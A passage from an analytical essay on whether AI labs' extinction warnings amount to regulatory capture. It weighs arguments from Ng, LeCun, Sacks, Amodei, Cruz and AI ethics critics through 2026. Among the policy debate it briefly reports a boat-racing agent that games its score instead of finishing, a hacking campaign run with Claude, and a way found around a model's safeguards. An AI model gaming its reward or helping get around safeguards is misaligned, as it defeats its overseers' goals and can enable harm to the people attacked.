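1/1,000 × 1/100 × 1/100 = 1/10,000,000

Ng called the calculation hypothetical and some of its assumptions debatable. The result depends heavily on them. If each factor were ten times larger, it would be 1 in 10,000. Multiplying the factors is also valid only if each one assumes that the earlier failures have already happened. If the leading systems were trained in similar ways, a flaw that corrupted one might well affect the others, and 1 in 100 would be too low. The calculation also covers only one route to extinction and leaves out catastrophes that kill fewer people. Unlike most accusations of capture, it includes an argument about the danger, but it offers no evidence of any company's motives.

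The claim about open models has a firmer basis. Developers cannot recall published weights, so revoking a licence after release would come too late, and an agency with the powers Altman described would have reason to be stricter with open models before release. The effect would have depended on the licensing threshold Congress set, since open models below it would have needed no licence. Elon Musk replied to Ng that the danger lay in supercomputer clusters costing billions, "not some startup in a garage". His reply addresses the worry about small firms but does little to address the position of Meta, which could afford such clusters and wanted to publish its models.

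Ng objected to any regulatory threshold based on computation. He compared it to regulating electric motors by horsepower, when either a large or a small motor could power machinery in a bioweapons lab. He would regulate applications, such as medical devices and weapons, and require more transparency for products that reach many people, so a chatbot with 100 million users would face stricter rules than a research project with 100 users.

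Ng and Altman both wanted to spare small developers, but they disagreed about what makes AI dangerous. Ng's rule addresses the danger if it comes from wide use, but Altman's preferred threshold makes more sense if one user could do enormous damage with a capable enough model, because the risk then depends little on how many other people use it.

It is plausible that the leading labs fear open models, but this is harder to document. Ng said there were "definitely" such companies, without giving an example. Transformer's *Silicon Valley should put the mask back on* quotes a later interview in which Satya Nadella, the chief executive of Microsoft, said that a company may do all the hard work of building a model and still be "one copy away from that being commoditized". This is good evidence that a lab has something to lose, but it doesn't show how any lab responds. Huang's letter supporting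 open weights doesn't settle whether the labs fear open models. Axios listed Google and OpenAI among the signatories but not Anthropic, and a company gives up little by signing.

The last step is an inference about motive. To support it, a critic would need evidence such as an internal message, or a lobbyist's request for rules that would hurt open models without reducing the risk. Ng's statement to the Senate contains no such evidence. Altman's testimony is the best public evidence, and it is ambiguous. He asked for the licensing requirement, but he also asked Congress to spare small developers, which counts against a plan to shut them out. However, the exemption would not have protected an open model that caught up with OpenAI's best.

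LeCun also offered a second explanation that is hard to reconcile with the first. According to The Decoder's *Meta's AI chief says OpenAI's and Google Deepmind's AI optimism is overblown*, he blamed the calls for regulation on a "superiority complex" among leading companies, which believe that only they can develop AI safely. He called this "incredibly arrogant". People who really believe this are not inventing a danger to protect their sales, though the rules they write might still have that effect.

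Garry Tan, who runs the start-up accelerator Y Combinator, told TheWrap in *AI Doomers Are Finally Getting Some Long Overdue Blowback* that people who warn of doom and ask for heavy regulation might be "unintentionally aiding big tech firms", because only the largest companies could cope with it. Tan's version of the charge is easier to defend than Ng's or LeCun's because it doesn't depend on a claim about motive. It leaves open whether the regulation would be worth having.

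### The replies from Hinton and Hassabis

Hinton replied to Ng on X that he had left Google to speak freely about the existential threat, and that this did not fit the idea of a "big-tech conspiracy." LeCun answered that Hinton and Bengio were "inadvertently helping" people who wanted to protect their business by banning open research and open models.

Hinton and Ng were partly addressing different claims. Hinton's resignation is evidence that someone can hold these fears without a commercial motive, so the same fears in a chief executive do not prove one. But Ng had not claimed that everyone who worried was part of a plot, and a company can exploit a warning that an independent scientist gives in good faith. In his answer, LeCun accepted that Hinton was sincere and dropped any suggestion that he was part of a conspiracy. That left a charge against the companies, which Hinton's departure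 from Google could neither confirm nor refute.

Two days after LeCun's post, Hassabis denied that Google DeepMind was seeking regulatory capture and said he disagreed with most of LeCun's comments, according to NBC Chicago's *Google DeepMind boss hits back at Meta AI chief over 'fearmongering' claim*. He listed three kinds of risk: near-term harms such as misinformation and bias, misuse by bad actors, and loss of control over systems more capable than people. He wanted to start discussing the third early, not "on the eve of some of these dangerous things happening".

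The list is a fair answer to the claim that the labs talked only about extinction, but it would not have reassured open-source developers. Hassabis described misuse as a question of "proliferation" and of access to AI systems, and LeCun feared limits on access. The two men disagreed about policy whether or not Hassabis had a commercial motive.

### The critics and the labs since 2023

Altman later stopped pressing for licensing. In May 2025 he told senators that the United States needed "sensible regulation" that "does not slow us down", which Fortune (2025) described as very different from his earlier testimony. That he gave up on licensing rather easily is some evidence that he had not wanted it mainly to keep out competitors. A critic could answer that Washington had lost interest in licensing by then and that Altman adjusted to what he could get.

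LeCun directed the charge at Anthropic in November 2025, after the company reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude to carry out much of a hacking campaign against technology firms, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Only a handful of the intrusions succeeded. Senator Chris Murphy wrote that AI would "destroy us" unless regulation became a national priority. LeCun told him, "You're being played by people who want regulatory capture" (IBTimes UK, *Anthropic Unveils AI-Driven Online Espionage Plot, But Meta's AI Expert Disagrees*). He said they were using "dubious studies" to get open-source models regulated out of existence.

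Some security professionals were also unimpressed. The Stack quoted a consultant who complained that Anthropic had published no indicators of compromise, the technical traces that would help other organisations recognise the attack. This omission made the report less useful and harder to check, but it didn't show that the campaign was invented. LeCun also shared a post by someone who had asked Claude to look for evidence in Anthropic's report. This was a weak test because Claude couldn't add any facts about the attack by reading the report.

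The incident was an odd one to use against open models because the attackers had used Claude, whose weights Anthropic does not release. The connection LeCun feared was indirect. Transformer noted that open-weight models would eventually be able to run such operations too, and their developers would have no way to cut off an attacker.

Later evidence also made Anthropic's warnings about hacking harder to dismiss as hype. In 2026, engineers at Microsoft were using Mythos, a newer Anthropic model, to find weaknesses in their company's code. When one asked whether it lived up to Anthropic's claims, a manager answered "Yes", according to a recording ProPublica reviewed for an article carried by Techdirt. The exchange suggests that the danger Anthropic described was real, though it doesn't verify the 2025 report.

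LeCun was already preparing to leave Meta when he attacked the report, according to The Decoder. By January 2026 his new venture was developing AI that learns about the physical world from video. He still rejected the technical premise behind much of the alarm. Fortune (2026) reported his view that no system trained only on text, including large language models, will reach human-level intelligence, whereas Hassabis expected human-level AI in five to ten years. Even if LeCun is right, his argument applies better to the risk of extinction than to hacking, since a model can break into a bank without human-level general intelligence. Ng was also still complaining in 2026 about lobbying for regulatory capture and against open source.

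Open models have spread widely. Andreessen's firm, a16z, reported that Chinese open models accounted for as much as 30 percent of all AI use in some weeks of 2025. In January 2026, downloads of Qwen, a family of open models from the Chinese company Alibaba, passed 700 million on one popular site. These figures can't show what licensing would have done, since Congress never created the agency Altman proposed. But they weaken LeCun's prediction in one respect, because an American licensing law could most easily stop American developers and would now leave much of the world's supply of open models in place.

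In July 2026 Hassabis gave the critics a more definite proposal to oppose when he suggested a standards body that would test all frontier models, whether "open or closed" (Axios, *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, 2026). If the voluntary tests worked, developers would have to pass them before deploying a frontier model in the United States. Hassabis wanted a board with an independent majority and some open-source representatives, which might guard against the favouritism LeCun had predicted. But Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) pointed out that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already had the lawyers, security teams and government contacts to get through a complicated certification process, which start-ups and open-source developers would find much harder.

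## The charge from the Trump White House since 2025

Sacks had been making the barrier version of the charge since 2023, warning repeatedly on *All-In*, the podcast he co-hosts, that the leading AI labs would push for regulations only they could comply with. JD Vance, then a senator, told a congressional hearing in July 2024 that he worried about "preemptive overregulation attempts" that would "entrench the tech incumbents". *At the heart of Anthropic's clashes with the U.S. government* (Kahn, 2026) recounts both episodes. In 2025 Vance became vice president and Sacks joined the government, and both could act on that suspicion. The administration's quarrel with Anthropic began over state law.

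### The ten-year moratorium

In 2025 the administration backed a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation, which was part of Trump's One Big Beautiful Bill, a large tax and spending package. Dozens of states had recently passed AI laws, and a bipartisan group of state attorneys general opposed the moratorium, according to *In 10 years, all bets are off*. Amodei wrote in an opinion piece that he sympathised with worries about inconsistent state laws but thought the moratorium "far too blunt an instrument". He proposed a federal standard that would require frontier developers to publish how they test their models. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium from the bill.

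A company trying to escape regulation would presumably have welcomed the moratorium, so Anthropic's opposition is evidence against the charge that it wanted weak rules, at least in 2025. But it does little to support the charge that Anthropic wanted rules that would keep out smaller competitors. Publishing a testing policy costs even a small developer little, and Amodei said he would prefer one federal rule to a patchwork of state ones.

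Republicans kept pursuing preemption. In September 2025 Ted Cruz, who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, released a "light-touch" plan that could override state rules, according to Roll Call's *Ted Cruz looks to advance Trump AI strategy with new framework* (2025). Later that month Newsom signed California's SB 53. Anthropic was the only major AI company to support the bill publicly.

### The October 2025 exchange

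The essay that provoked Sacks, *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear* (Clark, 2025), began as a speech at a conference in Berkeley. Clark compared humanity to a child who sees frightening shapes in a dark bedroom, then turns on the light and finds a pile of clothes on a chair. But people who turn the light on AI, he said, find "a real and mysterious creature, not a simple and predictable machine".

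Clark gave several reasons for his fear. Tests of Anthropic's latest model had found many more signs that it was aware of its situation. AI systems were also starting to write some of the code for their successors. He also still thought about an experiment from 2016, when he and Amodei worked at OpenAI. An AI agent in a boat-racing game kept driving in circles and setting its boat on fire because this earned more points than finishing the race.

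Clark's policy requests were mild. He wanted the public to make AI companies share information about jobs, child safety and misaligned systems: "Force us to publish details on this." He did not ask for licensing or an approval agency. Another passage is more useful to his critics. In it, he predicted that there would "surely be some crisis" and said that a public crisis gives policymakers "air cover for more ambitious things". This could describe a plan to exploit fear, or ordinary advice to have policies ready before an emergency. He also accused some people of spending "tremendous amounts of money" to persuade the public that AI is only a tool.

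Sacks responded the next day with the post that Pietsch quoted, blaming Anthropic for a "state regulatory frenzy". Sriram Krishnan, a senior White House adviser on AI, shared one of Sacks's posts and extended the criticism beyond Anthropic. Nolan (2025), in *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*, reported that Krishnan accused an "AI safety industrial complex" of using its influence in California to impose AI rules on every other state.

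Krishnan thought the safety groups were angry about losing influence and had long been allies of the left. If he was right, a political movement was using one state to govern the others. That may be objectionable, but it is regulatory capture only if the resulting laws serve the AI industry or part of it.

Clark called Sacks's attack "perplexing" and said Anthropic was "extremely lined up" with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. He said the company had supported SB 53 only because Congress had not acted, and he compared transparency rules to food and medicine labels. He also hoped simple rules would prevent the "reactive, restrictive regulatory approach" that he thought had hurt the nuclear industry. Backing light rules now to avoid heavy ones later is a commercial motive, but it fits the weak-rules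 version of the capture charge much better than the version Sacks alleged.

Those who joined in on both sides had money at stake. Reid Hoffman, who called Anthropic "one of the good guys", is a partner at a venture capital firm that has invested in it. Elon Musk, who endorsed Sacks, runs the competing lab xAI. Sacks denied that he was targeting Anthropic. He pointed out that the White House had recently approved Claude for government use, and said the company had chosen to present itself "as a foe of the Trump administration".

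### Amodei's statement of 21 October

*A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* (Amodei, 2025) answered Sacks's post a week later, without naming him. Much of the statement was about Anthropic's good relations with the government. The company had a two-year, $200 million agreement with the Pentagon, offered Claude to federal agencies for $1, and had praised Trump's AI Action Plan, though its response to the plan had also asked for strict export controls on chips and for transparency standards. None of this answers a charge of capture, since a company can work closely with a government and still try to shape the rules in its own favor.

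The part about state law was more relevant to the charge. Amodei noted that senators of both parties had rejected the moratorium almost unanimously, which makes it hard to present opposition to the moratorium as one company's scheme. He said that SB 53 exempts companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue, and that Anthropic had proposed an early version of this exemption. The law would apply to Anthropic itself, whose annualized revenue had by then grown from $1 billion to $7 billion in nine months.

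He also argued that hurting start-ups would make no sense for Anthropic because it sells to tens of thousands of them. That is a good reason not to harm companies that build products on Claude, but it doesn't apply to start-ups that train competing models, which are the subject of the barrier version of the charge.

Amodei argued that the real danger to American leadership was selling advanced chips to Chinese data centres, and that Anthropic had given up significant revenue by refusing to serve Chinese-controlled companies. The lost revenue is some evidence of sincerity. But limits on chip sales also hold back the Chinese developers whose open models compete with Claude, so the policy costs Anthropic less than he implied.

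The statement ended by defending Claude against claims of political bias. 404 Media's *Anthropic Promises Trump Admin Its AI Is Not Woke* traced that defence to Sacks's accusation that the company was producing "woke AI". A chatbot's left-wing bias has no bearing on whether its maker has captured a regulator, but the two accusations appeared together from then on.

### The argument behind the post

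Sacks's statements over two years contain a better argument than the October post. A start-up that sells software online may have customers in all fifty states from its first day. If each state writes its own AI law, the start-up has to follow many sets of definitions and reporting duties or stop selling in some states. A large lab can hire lawyers to handle this. Sacks called such differing state laws a "patchwork" that would stifle innovation. And because many leading labs are in California, a law passed there can work as a national law that no one outside the state voted for.

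The second part of the charge concerns how the companies giving the warnings behave. Clark said he was deeply afraid, but he also said that the leading labs had spent tens of billions of dollars on infrastructure that year and would spend hundreds of billions the next. Sacks returned to this contradiction in September 2026, when the labs asked for help in slowing down. Constantin reported his reply that if they did not want superintelligence, they could simply agree not to build it. On this view, a company that believed its own warnings would stop without waiting for a law. The usual answer is that a lab that stops alone only lets a less careful one take the lead.

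His third argument is about speed. "Permissionless innovation is how America won the internet," he wrote in July 2026, after a strong performance by Kimi K3, a Chinese model. He wanted to address risks "in a targeted way". Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026) interpreted the post as a response to Anthropic, which five weeks earlier had proposed letting the government block frontier models that fail independent safety tests, with penalties tied to a company's global revenue. Under that proposal, an American company would have to wait for a decision while its Chinese competitor released the next model.

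Sacks also treats competition as protection against the dangers of AI. Fortune (2025) reported that in August 2025 he declared that "the Doomer narratives were wrong" and listed vigorous competition first among four reasons for thinking that AI was having a good effect on the economy. On this view, no company can dominate the rest if many have capable systems, so a rule that reduced their number would make the world less safe, even if every remaining lab followed it perfectly.

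The patchwork argument is the strongest of these, and Amodei largely accepts it. But until Congress passes a law, he would rather have a few state rules, while Sacks would rather have none.

The argument about China is weaker. Gary Marcus, who had testified beside Altman in 2023, replied in *An open letter to David Sacks* that China was closing the gap, but not because the United States had too much AI regulation. Kimi K3 appeared when no American model needed federal approval, so approval delays cannot explain its success. Part of the argument still holds, because a close competitor makes any future delay riskier. But Sacks had also vocally supported loosening export controls on chips to China, according to Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*. Anyone worried mainly about a Chinese lead would need to explain why waiting for a safety test was a greater threat than selling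 China the hardware.

The October post was premature as evidence about Anthropic, which was then supporting a disclosure law. Anthropic's June 2026 proposal, which would let the government keep a model off the market, came much closer to the regime Sacks had described.

### The administration starts testing models

Sacks left his White House post on 26 March 2026, when his time as a special government employee ran out, Reuters reported. He became co-chair of the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, which makes recommendations but doesn't run policy. Within weeks the administration was moving in a direction he disliked.

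In April Anthropic limited the release of Mythos Preview, a model that could find and exploit security weaknesses in software. The announcement alarmed Washington, according to NPR's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026). Trump planned to sign an executive order on AI and cybersecurity on 21 May but postponed it, saying he disliked "certain aspects" of it. *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats* (Mitchell, 2026) says he reportedly changed his mind after calls from Sacks and technology executives.

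Trump signed a narrower version on 2 June. It asks developers of advanced models to give the government access 30 days before release, down from 90 in earlier drafts, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). Participation is voluntary, and one clause rules out using the order to create mandatory licensing. In *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026), the law firm Arnold & Porter still called the order the administration's most significant step toward federal oversight of AI.

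Before the order, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, already had voluntary agreements with major developers to test models for national security risks. Another law firm, Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), noted that this work began under President Biden.

The government then went well beyond voluntary testing. In June someone found a way around the safeguards on Fable, the version of Mythos that Anthropic had built for wider release. The Commerce Department imposed export controls on both models, and Anthropic had to disable Mythos for all users for about two weeks. An official told Politico that a company can't tell everyone "your product might destroy the world" and expect the government to stay out. OpenAI held back the wide release of its new model, GPT-5.6, at the government's request.

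These events weaken the "fear-mongering" half of Sacks's accusation, because his own side had begun to act on the fear. But they don't clearly show that the danger was real. More than 100 security experts argued that the method used on Fable exposed no capability that other models lacked, and Kahn thought the administration seemed to relish the chance to punish Anthropic. The Pentagon had already labelled the company a "supply chain risk" after it refused contract language on the military use of its models.

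The "capture" half of the charge is also hard to reconcile with the regulator's decision to take Anthropic's best model off the market, which a firm in control of its regulator would hardly choose. Sacks could reply that Anthropic had not yet succeeded, and that officials had at least begun to accept its view of the risk. But the best evidence of industry influence in this episode concerns the weakening of the June order. A technology investor and several executives reportedly called the president, who then signed a milder rule. Though nobody has shown that the calls caused the changes, they resemble what Carpenter and Moss call corrosive capture more closely than anything in Clark's essay does.

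Sacks meanwhile complained that the warnings were backfiring. When Senator Bernie Sanders proposed that the government own half of the big AI companies, Sacks opposed the bill but admitted that it appealed even to conservatives. Fortune (2026) reported that he blamed AI chief executives for stressing the risks without explaining the benefits. This complaint is hard to reconcile with the one from October, because talk that encourages voters to take half of a company is a poor way to protect it.

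### The August 2026 exchange

In August, Gavin Baker, a technology investor, said on *All-In* that "multiple people I trust" had told him Amodei said Anthropic might one day be the only private company in the world. Sacks called the idea "hubristic" and repeated the capture charge. Anthropic's communications chief, Sasha de Marigny, called the story "complete and utter nonsense" (Kahn, 2026, *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'*). Sacks noted that Amodei himself had not directly denied it. Baker thanked another user on X for "setting the record straight", but said that many people found the story believable because it matched Amodei's public messaging. Without a named witness or a recording, the remark is hearsay and proves nothing about Anthropic's aims.

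Amodei, who rarely uses X, replied on 15 August with a long post. He rejected the choice between concentrating AI through regulation and distributing it widely. He wrote that Silicon Valley tends to assume regulation means capture, while many people elsewhere see it as a limit on corporate power. He thought which of these was true depended on the regulation. He argued that fair institutions can spread power, citing courts, which protect vulnerable people better than mob justice does. He said that Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow the frontier companies and help smaller competitors, for instance through exemptions and through stricter tests for the most capable models.

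He then argued that AI concentrates power whether or not anyone regulates it, because models improve with the computing power spent on them. Open weights help only somewhat, since running the models still takes chips. Vipra and Korinek had also traced concentration to the cost of training, but they listed regulatory capture among the possible results of concentration.

The post also showed how far the two sides had moved toward each other. Amodei was "very supportive" of the administration's reported plan to test frontier models, and open-weight models as they approached the frontier. He wrote that six months earlier, most of the industry had still wanted to preempt every state law with no apparent federal approach to replace them. Addressing his own reputation for gloom, he blamed the public's dislike of AI on a "crisis of trust" and said the fairest criticism of companies like his was that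 they had not yet delivered the benefits they promised, according to *Dario Amodei admits AI suffers from a crisis of trust* (Ma, 2026).

Sacks answered that Amodei wanted "a DMV for AI", a reference to the state motor vehicle offices that many Americans associate with waiting in line. He wrote that such an agency would "create long queues as AI models wait for testing and approval" and that China would not accept such a constraint. According to Sacks, Amodei thought frontier AI was "too powerful to distribute", while Sacks and his allies thought it was "too powerful to centralize".

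Kahn took Amodei's side. He pointed out that San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants, even though its food safety rules are probably easier for large chains to follow. He also said that China already has stricter rules than the United States on labelling AI-generated content. The restaurant comparison isn't very reassuring, because only a few companies can train a frontier model. Thousands of people can afford to open a restaurant, so the city would still have plenty if paperwork drove some out of business.

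In September Sacks told the labs to stop asking for an approval process and be held accountable through product liability instead. Under liability law, companies would not have to wait for approval, since courts act only after someone has suffered harm. But that makes liability a weak safeguard against catastrophe, because no company could pay for a disaster on the scale that Amodei fears. Liability could also hurt the open-weight developers whom Sacks wants to protect, because they cannot recall a model once people misuse it. In July he had said that treating Chinese open models as stolen technology would "put a dagger through the heart" of American open source (*David Sacks Warns Anthropic Doesn't Want Competition* (2026)).

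### Congress

Cruz made the charge in Congress more fully than anyone else. In a statement that the Senate Commerce Committee published as *Congress Should Not Allow a Big Govt-Big Tech Takeover of AI*, he said that AI companies announce that their products are too dangerous to go unregulated, place former employees in the executive branch and Congress to write the rules, and then applaud the new bureaucracy. He called this "a tale as old as time: regulatory capture" and said that the existential dangers were "all theoretical". An investigator could at least check the claim about former employees by finding out who drafted which provisions.

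Other senators treated the labs' warnings as genuine. After Anthropic reported the Chinese hacking campaign in November 2025, Maggie Hassan, a Democrat, and Joni Ernst, a Republican, wrote to the Office of the National Cyber Director to ask when the company had alerted the government and whether the attackers had reached any federal agencies. Josh Hawley, a Republican who often attacks large technology companies, wanted "legislation on this" and had joined the Democrat Richard Blumenthal in a bill to evaluate advanced AI at the Department of Energy, according to Raw Story's *Clueless Capitol Hill jolted as latest tech development deemed too dangerous*. His support for testing counts against the claim that only the labs' friends want it.

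A group of Democrats led by Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had a different objection to the administration. In a press release, Gillibrand complained of "constantly changing dictates from the White House" and asked for a standard framework. Her complaint also bears on capture, because companies have more reason to seek personal favour when officials decide case by case which models they may release than they would under a published rule.

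Republican lawmakers tried again in November 2025 to preempt state enforcement of AI laws, as Quinlan (2025) reported in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*. In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed a House draft that would override state laws for three years instead of ten. One safety group said the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

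By September, senators were negotiating stricter federal rules in exchange for preemption. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) described a bill that would override state AI laws but also require developers to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of certain models it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge the decision in federal court. The negotiators, Senate majority leader John Thune, Democrat Amy Klobuchar and Cruz, had published no text and were still arguing over who would run the tests. Cruz now said he was working on catastrophic risks from biological and nuclear threats.

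## The AI ethics charge that extinction talk serves large technology companies

Many researchers who study AI's present harms share Cruz's view that the existential dangers are theoretical, but they want far more regulation of AI companies than he does. They argue that talk of extinction helps those companies by drawing attention away from the harm that the companies and their customers are already causing.

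### The pause letter and the replies

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on catastrophic risk, published an open letter asking AI labs to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. Musk signed it. The letter cited "Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper by Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell on the harms of large language models. Within days the four objected in a reply published by Gebru's Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR).

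DAIR's *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots* traced the harms of AI to "the acts of people and corporations deploying automated systems" and said regulators should concentrate on transparency, accountability and exploitative labour practices. It agreed with some recommendations in the letter calling for an AI pause, such as watermarks to help people tell real media from synthetic, but said "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed them, according to Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*. In Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, Mitchell complained that the letter promoted its supporters' priorities and said that ignoring active harms is "a privilege that some of us don't have".

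The letter's proposed pause at GPT-4's level would have hurt OpenAI more than almost anyone, so the letter is poor evidence that extinction talk serves the leading labs. The one-sentence statement that the labs' chief executives signed in May 2023 fits the accusation better. Dylan Baker, an engineer at DAIR, called it "self-serving hype disguised as raising the alarm" in Popular Science's *Big Tech's latest AI doomsday warning might be more of the same*.

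Hinton's resignation from Google that month drew a sharper response from Meredith Whittaker, president of the foundation behind the messaging app Signal, who had earlier organised Google employees against a military drone contract. Hinton had told CNN that Gebru's concerns were not as "existentially serious" as his own. In Fast Company's *Researcher Meredith Whittaker says AI's biggest risk isn't 'consciousness'*, Whittaker answered that AI's current harms fall hardest on Black people, women, disabled people and insecure workers, and that Hinton really meant "Those aren't existential to me." She thought ghost stories about machines distracted people from the handful of corporations that control the technology.

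Whittaker also said there was no evidence that large models have a spark of consciousness, and that people can still unplug the servers. But most of the catastrophes that the labs describe don't require consciousness. A model could help someone make a weapon or break into a power company without being conscious.

Alex Hanna, DAIR's director of research, and Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, gave the most complete short version of the argument in their 2023 Scientific American article, *AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*. They listed harms such as wrongful arrests, deepfake pornography, discrimination in housing and health care, and management software that cheats workers of wages. They accused corporate labs of using "pseudoscientific research reports" to point regulators towards imaginary scenarios. They later wrote a book, *The AI Con: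 How to Fight Big Tech's Hype and Create the Future We Want* (Bender and Hanna, 2025).

Part of their case is weaker now than it was in 2023, when they compared language models to enormous Magic 8 Balls, with no understanding and no ability to reason. The hacking ability of Anthropic's Mythos is dangerous whether or not one calls what it does reasoning. But their list of present harms doesn't depend on whether models can understand or reason. For example, police can arrest the wrong person because of a face recognition system that nobody considers intelligent.

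### How fear could help a company

"Distraction" covers several arguments, and they need different evidence.

One form of the charge is that extinction warnings work as advertising, because a company that says its product could end the world is also telling investors and customers that the product is extremely powerful. Bender described such warnings to the BBC as part of a "pattern of unsubstantiated claims of power", according to Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026). The AI Now Institute, which studies the power of technology companies, makes a similar argument in *The AGI Mythology*. It compares extinction warnings to failed attempts at censorship, which only make more people look. It argues that the warnings promote AI adoption and strengthen the industry, even when the speaker wants to restrain it.

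*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) offers a simpler explanation for the boom, which is that ChatGPT attracted the investment and the faster development that followed made more people worry about extinction. The warnings may have contributed to the boom, but a critic would have to separate their effect from that of a product millions of people were using. Publicizing fear can also hurt the companies, as Sacks complained after Sanders proposed public ownership.

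Of the claims that make up this charge, researchers have most directly tested the claim that talk of extinction crowds out other issues by using up legislators' and journalists' limited time.

Another argument is that people who picture the danger as a machine escaping control may overlook the responsibility of the company that built it and the employer or police force that used it. The Stochastic Parrots statement named "people and corporations" for this reason. However, the main catastrophic-risk proposals put legal responsibility on companies. SB 53 places its duties on developers, and Anthropic's June 2026 proposal tied penalties to a company's global revenue. The argument is stronger for firms that use AI, because a law about how labs test for loss of control places no duties on an employer who uses biased software to reject applicants.

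The last argument is that a government worried about frontier models will turn to the labs for expert advice. AI Now contrasts the labs with nurses who want a say in how hospitals use AI and parents who oppose face recognition in classrooms. These people know things about those settings that an AI engineer does not, but a committee on superintelligence would be unlikely to consult them. Of the four arguments, this one comes closest to describing regulatory capture. The influence it describes resembles Kwak's cultural capture and could arise even if every warning were sincere.

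### TESCREAL

Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres attribute the warnings more to ideology than to marketing. In 2023 they coined the term "TESCREAL", which stands for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Roughly, the first four look forward to technology that will remake human beings, surpass human intelligence or spread it through space. Rationalists, in this sense, are a community devoted to better reasoning. Effective altruists try to do as much good as possible with limited money and time, and longtermists give great weight to people who may live in the distant future.

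Gebru and Torres published their argument in the journal First Monday in 2024. DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle* summarises their claim that the TESCREAL ideologies motivate much of the effort to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI with broadly human-level abilities, and are rooted in twentieth-century Anglo-American eugenics. They argue that the people building AGI then use the language of "safety" and "benefiting humanity" to evade accountability. Gebru and Torres urge researchers to work on defined tasks for which they can develop safety protocols.

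If this is right, many of the people who warn of extinction are sincere, which is somewhat at odds with Baker's description of the warnings as hype. An ideology can still serve a company without anyone planning it. But the history is weak evidence about the size of the risk, because a forecast of what an AI system will do may be correct even if the forecaster belongs to a movement with ugly origins. The recommendation would also end the labs' central project, which some people who fear extinction would welcome.

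### Why these critics want more regulation

Sacks and the ethics critics both accuse AI companies of fearmongering, but they disagree about what government should do. Sacks concludes that it should do less. The critics think it should regulate what companies already do and take advice from someone other than the companies.

Sacks and the ethics critics disagree mainly about markets. Sacks trusts competition to keep AI safe and spread its benefits. The ethics critics also dislike concentrated power, but they would object to discriminatory hiring software whether it came from one large company or a hundred start-ups. The AI Now Institute's *Recasting Regulation as a Barrier to Innovation* describes a "swift and aggressive narrative attack" on AI regulation and a complete reversal of the US federal position. It thus treats the White House's main argument as another narrative that favors the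 industry.

Whittaker told Context that privacy laws and labour organising offered the best chance of curbing the big technology companies. She said meaningful regulation would come from demands by "the people who are most at risk of harm". She feared the industry already had too much influence in shaping the rules, so a stronger agency staffed and advised by the labs would have done little to address her concern.

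### Immature science as a reason to wait

In *Anti-Regulatory AI*, Yew and Judge (2025) examine how companies use technical work to influence the law. Both were affiliated with the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, a safety research group, so the criticism came partly from inside the field. They borrow a distinction from a 2003 article by the legal scholar Tim Wu. A company can use technology to avoid a law, for example by arguing that encrypted data no longer counts as personal data, or it can try to change the law it expects to face, usually by lobbying. Yew and Judge argue that safety evaluations, the tests labs run on their models, can also be a way to change the law.

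In their example, a lab voluntarily promises to add certain safeguards if its tests show a dangerous capability. To make the promise credible, the lab presents the tests as rigorous. OpenAI has called its tests "science-backed". But when governments consider binding rules, the labs stress that the science is young. OpenAI told the US government in 2023 that evaluation practices were "nascent" and that officials should help them mature. In 2024 Amodei used the same word when discussing SB 1047, and called this "a reason not to legislate too prescriptively, too early".

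Companies then pay for more research on evaluation. University researchers and government institutes take part, which gives the tests more authority and makes the voluntary policies look more adequate. Yew and Judge compare this with the credit rating agencies, which had a strong incentive to give good ratings to the banks that paid them.

Both of the labs' claims can be true, because a test may be good enough to justify a precaution but too unreliable to write into a statute. Yew and Judge describe an effect that safety work can have, without claiming that the techniques fail or that the companies are lying about them. Proving capture would still require evidence that the argument about immature science changed a particular law for the worse. Amodei's later conduct also complicates the example, since by November 2026 he was asking Congress for compulsory audits.

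The example fits the weak-rules version of the charge better than the distraction version, because it doesn't depend on extinction drawing attention away from bias. Yew and Judge also apply the analysis to companies that favour openness. Google asked the EU to leave open-source software out of the AI Act, citing innovation, and the final law contains an exemption. The AI Alliance, whose members include Meta and IBM, sought similar exceptions to SB 1047.

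Rodrigo Ochigame made a similar argument about "ethical AI" in 2019, saying that companies had promoted talk of bias and fairness to steer governments towards voluntary principles, for instance by offering police "unbiased" face recognition. So talk of present harms has been useful to companies too, which weakens the idea that they need talk of extinction in particular to keep regulators away.

### Does fear of extinction reduce concern about present harms?

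*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three survey experiments run in 2024 with 10,800 participants. The first had 3,000 Americans, the second had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third had 4,800 Americans. Hoes and Gilardi recruited all participants through the online platform Prolific and balanced the samples for gender and ideology.

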